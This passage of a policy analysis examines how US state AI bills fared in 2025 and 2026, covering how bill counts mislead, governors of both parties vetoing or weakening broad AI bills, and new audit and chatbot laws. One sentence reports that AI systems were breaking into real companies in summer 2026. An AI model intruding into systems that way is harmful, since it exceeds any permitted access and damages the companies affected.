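The gap is large, but counting in August makes it look larger than it is. Most legislatures in Republican states finish by early summer, whereas Newsom makes most of his decisions in September and October and Hochul often waits until December. Winters and Weiland treat all 846 unsigned bills as failures, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both still pending in August. States that voted for Harris would have needed to sign about 104 more bills after the count to close the gap. That is a lot, so some of the difference may be real.

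A presidential vote is also a rough measure of party control, since Virginia voted for Harris while it had a Republican governor. A count of laws is a poor guide to their content. A tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals listed only 56 bills in 2025 that would have regulated private companies' use of AI in general, and six had passed by July.

MultiState counts ten AI laws in New York in 2025, but only the RAISE Act put broad duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Among the narrower laws, one provides $90 million for a research computing project, another makes state agencies list their automated decision tools, and a third requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. Some of the narrower laws do have force, such as one that stops landlords from using algorithms to agree not to compete on rents. California's SB 52 proposed a similar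 ban before the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it.

The governor's party has been a poor predictor of how broad AI bills fare. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed one. Democrats Lamont, Hochul, Polis and Newsom each blocked, weakened or delayed at least one, even though their own party controlled the legislature and had written the bill. A Texas Republican wrote a strict bill and then withdrew it. Governors may have more in common with each other than with their parties' legislators, because voters hold them responsible for the whole state's economy and companies can threaten to leave it, but six cases are too few to establish this.

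### Governors in 2026

For a time, the industry could lose in a legislature and still expect help from the governor. By September 2026 that had become less certain, according to PYMNTS. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, said that legislators had become more eager to regulate AI as polls turned against the technology. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had frightened some states at first, but the Justice Department had not brought the threatened lawsuits. Anger over data centres had also begun to pressure governors who had been friendly to the industry, including Abbott and Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro.

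Several laws support this account. Rhode Island enacted safeguards for chatbots in June. In July, Illinois adopted SB 315, which Kalkar and colleagues say will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Legislators had removed audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In September, Newsom signed the audit bills and SB 1119, a year after vetoing a stricter bill on children's chatbots.

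The pattern was different earlier in the year. Hochul signed the weaker RAISE Act in March, and Polis signed Colorado's narrower law in May. Virginia had a new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, but HB 797, enacted in April, only requires a commission to study whether independent evaluators would be useful. Most of the evidence for any change among governors dates from the summer, when AI systems were breaking into real companies and an election was approaching.

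Some of the companies had also changed their positions by then. OpenAI supported SB 1119 and both of California's audit bills. According to PYMNTS, the company was also promoting "reverse federalism", a plan to get states to adopt the same safety standard. A governor who signs a bill that the largest developer supports has not necessarily turned against the industry. Massachusetts may be a harder test, since its legislators have been considering a safety bill that could be stronger than the laws in Illinois, California and New York.
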